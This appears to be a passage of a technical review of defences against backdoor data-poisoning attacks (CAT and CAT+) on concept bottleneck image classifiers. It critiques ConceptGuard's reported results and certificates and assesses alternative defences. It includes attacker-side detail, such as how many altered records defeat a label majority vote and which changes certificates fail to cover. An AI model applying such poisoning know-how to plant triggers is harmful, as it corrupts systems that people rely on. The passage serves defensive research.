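| 7 | 15.41% | 24.50% | 23.70% | 49.01% | 17.71% | 5.66% |
| 8 | 17.70% | 30.92% | 35.27% | 51.72% | 9.90% | 5.87% |
| 9 | 15.23% | 25.35% | 24.13% | 31.35% | 7.49% | 9.96% |
| 10 | 10.22% | 19.33% | 25.87% | 43.93% | 3.73% | 5.15% |

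On AwA, CAT+ was more successful against ConceptGuard with five groups than against an unprotected model. With four groups, ConceptGuard had no effect on CAT but almost stopped CAT+. On bird images with 10% of records altered, CAT+ was nearly twice as successful when ConceptGuard used eight groups as when it used five.

This is probably because each value of m divides the concepts differently, and the result depends on where the trigger concepts end up. An owner can't pick the best value from such a table, because measuring the success rate requires knowing the trigger. Ten groups would have been a good choice on AwA, but on birds it still left CAT+ with a 44% success rate at the higher injection rate.

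Lai and colleagues also list the bird results for three to six groups in the attack paper, where they call the defence a prototype. The figures are identical, so they do not come from a second experiment.

### Results for other target species

*Guarding the Gate* reports that the defence also works for 13 other bird species, but nine of the attack success rates its table lists without the defence belong to the wrong species and are too high. For class 48 under CAT+, the table shows a fall from 95.11% to 22.14%, but the first figure should be 4.51%, which would make the change a rise.

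With the correct figures, ConceptGuard lowers the average attack success rate from 34% to 16% for CAT+ and from 42% to 14% for CAT. In eight of the 26 cases, the protected model has the higher success rate. The most extreme case is CAT+ on class 104, where the rate is 16.03% with ConceptGuard and 0.07% without it. The figures for protected models could also be listed under the wrong species, which would make the individual comparisons meaningless but leave the averages roughly right.

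Most of the five-point accuracy gain that the group credits to ConceptGuard is probably due to fewer false labels. The unprotected models had 10% of their records altered, while the protected ones probably had only 5%. The protected models' clean accuracy of about 80% fits the group's other runs at 5% and is too high for its runs at 10%.

### What the certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular prediction. ConceptGuard's certificate comes from counting votes. Suppose that the trigger concepts fall into r groups and that the attacker fully controls the models for those groups. Each of them can take one vote away from the correct class y and give it to a rival, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction is therefore safe as long as r is at most half the gap. In the worst case every trigger concept is in a different group, so r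 equals the trigger size |e|, and the condition becomes

$$|e|\;\le\;\frac{N_y-\max_{l\neq y}\big(N_l+\mathbb{1}[l<y]\big)}{2}$$

where $N_l$ is the number of votes for class l. The term $\mathbb{1}[l<y]$ is 1 if the rival has a lower number than y, and so wins ties, and 0 otherwise.

With four groups, the limit is highest when the vote is unanimous. If the models all choose class 0, which wins any tie, the limit is 4/2 = 2 concepts. For any other species, it is 3/2, which rounds down to one concept. The triggers in the main experiment had 17 or 20 concepts.

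More groups would raise the limit, but not enough to be practical. Covering a 20-concept trigger for most species would take at least 41 groups and a unanimous vote. Each model would then have to tell 200 species apart using about three of the 116 concepts. On AwA, covering 17 concepts would take 35 groups with two or three concepts each.

*Guarding the Gate* derives a second version that checks every possible set of corrupted groups and takes the worst result over the whole test set. This version can be somewhat stronger because the same groups are corrupted for every test input. However, its pseudocode returns a certified accuracy of 100% whenever the trigger has more concepts than there are groups, because there are then no sets to check. For smaller triggers, a misplaced division makes the result almost zero. The program itself may be correct, but the paper reports no certified accuracy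 for either version. The reduction of over 70% that it describes "in terms of certified guarantees" is a reduction in measured success rates, for which it has no proof.

### False class labels reach every group

ConceptGuard's proof assumes that the attack affects a model only if the model's concept group contains a trigger concept. But CAT and CAT+ also change class labels, and every model trains on all the class labels, so the assumption is false for the attacks ConceptGuard is supposed to stop.

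The theorem sets no limit on how many class labels the attacker may change. In an extreme case, suppose the attacker relabels every gull as an albatross and leaves all the concept labels alone. The trigger size is zero, so according to the theorem no prediction can change, but every model would learn to call gulls albatrosses.

In the researchers' own experiments, altering 5% of the bird records lowered the clean accuracy of all four models by between 4 and 6 points, which suggests that the damage reaches every model. This is not conclusive, because all four groups of concepts probably also contained trigger concepts.

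The argument closely follows an earlier one for text classifiers in *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which the ConceptGuard paper does not cite. TextGuard uses a hash function to assign each word to a fixed group, then trains one classifier on each group. For attacks that change class labels, its guarantee compares the poisoned model with one trained on the same false labels but without the trigger words, so it covers only the effect of the trigger. Pei and colleagues' measurements of certified accuracy do include the damage from the false labels, because they train on data containing those labels.

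ConceptGuard's theorem would hold in concept space if ConceptGuard adopted the same reference point and TextGuard's fixed random seed. The fixed seed ensures that identical training data produce an identical model. Without it, even a model whose data the attacker never touched could vote differently after retraining. For a clean-label attack, which leaves the class labels correct, ConceptGuard would need only the fixed seed.

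ConceptGuard would still differ from TextGuard in two ways. A limit of one or two is useful for text triggers, which are often a single word, but a concept trigger can easily have 20 parts. Also, each TextGuard classifier receives only its own words, while every ConceptGuard model receives the whole photograph. An attacker who alters the pixels can therefore influence the concept predictors of all four models at once, even if the planted trigger is confined to one group, and the certificate doesn't cover that attack.

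Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, apply the same kind of vote to models that each use different input features. In the worst case, one false class label could change every model's prediction and invalidate the guarantee, so they also divide the training records, or at least the class labels, among the models. Each false label then affects only one model, and the guarantee holds as long as the altered features and false labels together number no more than half the vote gap.

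This repair is valid but would not protect the bird model. Altering 1% of the records adds about 60 false class labels, and a 20-concept trigger brings the total to 80. The vote gap would then have to be at least 160, which would require more models than there are concepts.

### Dividing the records instead

CAT and CAT+ leave the photographs unchanged, so one possible defence is to divide the training data by photograph. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced a defence that uses a hash function to split the training records into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and takes a vote. A version for false labels assigns each image to a part without using its label, so changing the label affects only one classifier. On CIFAR-10, this version guaranteed the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 300 false labels. The original method guaranteed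 the predictions for at least half against nine arbitrary insertions or deletions of training records.

In a CBM, a photograph's concept labels and class label could together count as its label. One altered record would then affect one classifier, whether the trigger had two concepts or 20. The guarantee would also apply to a photograph that the attacker has altered to produce the trigger. However, it would mean only that the model gives the same answer as one trained on clean data, and the clean model might be wrong too. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that this method does not protect against changes to the test input itself.

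Small classes are the main obstacle. A bird species with 30 training photographs can appear in at most 30 parts of the data, and a classifier trained on one part won't normally vote for a species absent from that part. The species can therefore win by at most 30 votes, so its predictions can be guaranteed against at most 15 altered records, or 0.25% of the training set. For an average AwA class with 373 photographs, the maximum is 186 records, or 1%. Both percentages are at most half the lowest injection rate that Lai and colleagues tested on the same dataset.

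In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) show how to give stronger guarantees for groups of classifiers that vote on a prediction. Older methods assume that one false label is enough to change a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many false labels it takes to change each vote, then find the smallest number that can change the overall result. Suppose eight classifiers vote for "gull" and three for "albatross". The attacker has to change three votes, so the older method guarantees the prediction against two false labels. If each vote takes five false labels to change, the attacker needs 15, and the guarantee rises to 14.

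On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts with this method gave a median guarantee up to 26.5% higher than splitting it into 1,000 parts did under the older approach. Using only ten parts would suit the bird data, since each classifier could have about three photographs of every species. But the exact calculation relies on the convenient mathematical form of infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't apply to the ResNet-50 in the attacked models, and it covers only class labels, not concept labels.

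No certificate against arbitrary changes can cover many more altered records on the bird dataset, because an attacker who can alter 30 records can relabel every photograph of one species, and the data then no longer show how to identify it. CAT does far less damage because it spreads its changes at random over 199 species. A vote among models trained on different photographs could therefore withstand many more of CAT's changes than any certificate guarantees, but no one seems to have tried this.

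### A majority vote within each species

Lai and colleagues skipped the majority vote that Koh and colleagues used to clean the bird labels, so their results don't show how the attacks cope with it. Suppose the target species has n real records, s of which already have a given trigger value, and the attacker adds a altered records that all have it. The value wins the vote if

$$a+s>\frac{n+a}{2},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad a>n-2s$$

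For a species with 30 real records, this gives:

| Real records that already have the trigger value | Altered records needed | Injection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 0.52% |
| 3 | 25 | 0.42% |
| 6 | 19 | 0.32% |
| 12 | 7 | 0.12% |

The lowest injection rate tested on birds was 1%, or about 60 records, so the trigger would have won the vote in every published bird experiment. At lower rates, an attacker could choose values that many albatrosses already have. Such a trigger would win the vote more easily, but it would also occur more often in ordinary photographs.

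The vote is harder to defeat when there are fewer classes. With K classes of equal size, a trigger value that the target class lacks wins the vote only if the injection rate is above 1/K. This threshold is 2% for AwA, which is the lowest rate tested, so the vote would be close to a tie for an average class at that rate. For a task with four equally common grades of arthritis, the threshold is 25%.

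The vote works well together with a count of the records in each class. To win the vote with concept values that the target class lacks, a dirty-label attacker must more than double the size of the class, and the count should reveal that increase.

### Checking the labels against the photographs

A vision-language model could check each concept label in the training set against its photograph. Whether this would expose a 20-concept trigger depends on how often the model disagrees with unaltered labels. In a test on bird photographs, a multimodal model agreed with human annotators about 70% of the time. At that rate, and if disagreements are independent, the model would disagree with about 35 of the 116 labels in an unaltered record and about 43 in a record with 20 altered labels. The number of disagreements typically varies by about 5 from record to record, so many altered records would look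 normal. If the model disagreed with only 10% of unaltered labels, the averages would be 12 and 28, and almost every altered record would stand out.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get more accurate concept labels. Experts label the concepts in a small share of the images. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty, then predicts the concepts in the other images from their similarity to the labelled ones, as measured by a vision-language model. Even when experts labelled only 1% of the data, the predicted concepts were more accurate than those from CBMs that relied on the vision-language model alone.

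In the bird dataset, 1% would be about 60 photographs. The owner could compare the predicted concepts with the supplied labels and review the records where the two disagree and the method is confident in its prediction. The expert labels would have to come from a source that the attacker can't edit.

The owner could also discard the supplied concept labels and train on the predicted ones, which would remove the planted trigger. The false class labels would remain, because the method of Debole and colleagues still trains its final layer on the class labels of the whole dataset. An attacker could exploit this by relabelling photographs that naturally contain a rare combination of concepts. Asking the vision-language model whether the bird is an albatross would address both problems, provided the model can recognise the species.

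### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Park and colleagues tried to make CBMs more robust to random label errors with sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss. This method looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change ε:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\;L(w+\varepsilon)$$

The limit ρ sets the size of the change. These are the class accuracies with and without the method:

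| Labels flipped at random | Birds, ordinary | Birds, sharpness-aware | AwA2, ordinary | AwA2, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 54.2% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 41.9% | 46.5% |

On birds, the gain is largest when there are no errors, so the method seems to improve the model generally without making it more tolerant of them. On AwA2, the gain grows from 1.3 to 4.7 points as errors increase.

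Neither result provides much evidence about defending against a backdoor. A method that discourages memorising could weaken CAT if the attack works because the concept predictor memorises individual photographs with false labels. But a trigger repeats the same values with the same class hundreds of times, and the class predictor could learn that pattern without memorising any single record. Like SPECTRA, sharpness-aware training appears to be untested on planted triggers.

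Park and colleagues also suggest correcting the concepts that the model is least certain about when it makes a prediction. This helps with ordinary errors, but it would probably miss a trigger. In a concept-space test, the attacker sets the trigger concepts to exactly 0 or 1. If the scores are probabilities, these values have no uncertainty, so a reviewer who starts with the most uncertain concepts would reach the trigger last.

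### Removing suspect concepts and retraining

An owner who suspects certain concepts could remove them from the model. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) developed a two-step method for models that have learned misleading shortcuts from biased data. First, experts inspect the model's explanations and remove concepts it should not rely on. Then CBDebug uses their choices to label individual training examples and retrains the model with bias correction and targeted changes to the data. It reduced reliance on the unwanted concepts significantly better than earlier retraining methods did. Enouen and Galhotra tested it on known accidental correlations, not planted triggers.

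This approach should work better against CAT than against CAT+, because an expert is more likely to object to concepts that have little to do with the target species. If CAT+ selects the target's most distinctive features, removing them would also make real albatrosses harder to recognise. Finding the trigger would be easiest in a CBM with a linear class predictor. The attacked models have a hidden layer, so the expert would need a separate tool to estimate each concept's influence.

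The expert would also have to find most of the trigger. If the owner removed 8 of its 20 concepts and retrained the model on the same records, the other 12 would still form a trigger. CAT+ with 12 concepts succeeded on 57.6% of inputs when it altered 5% of the bird records. Removing all 20 would eliminate the trigger but leave hundreds of gulls and other birds labelled "albatross". The owner would do better to search the training set for the discovered trigger, delete the matching records and retrain with the full list of concepts.
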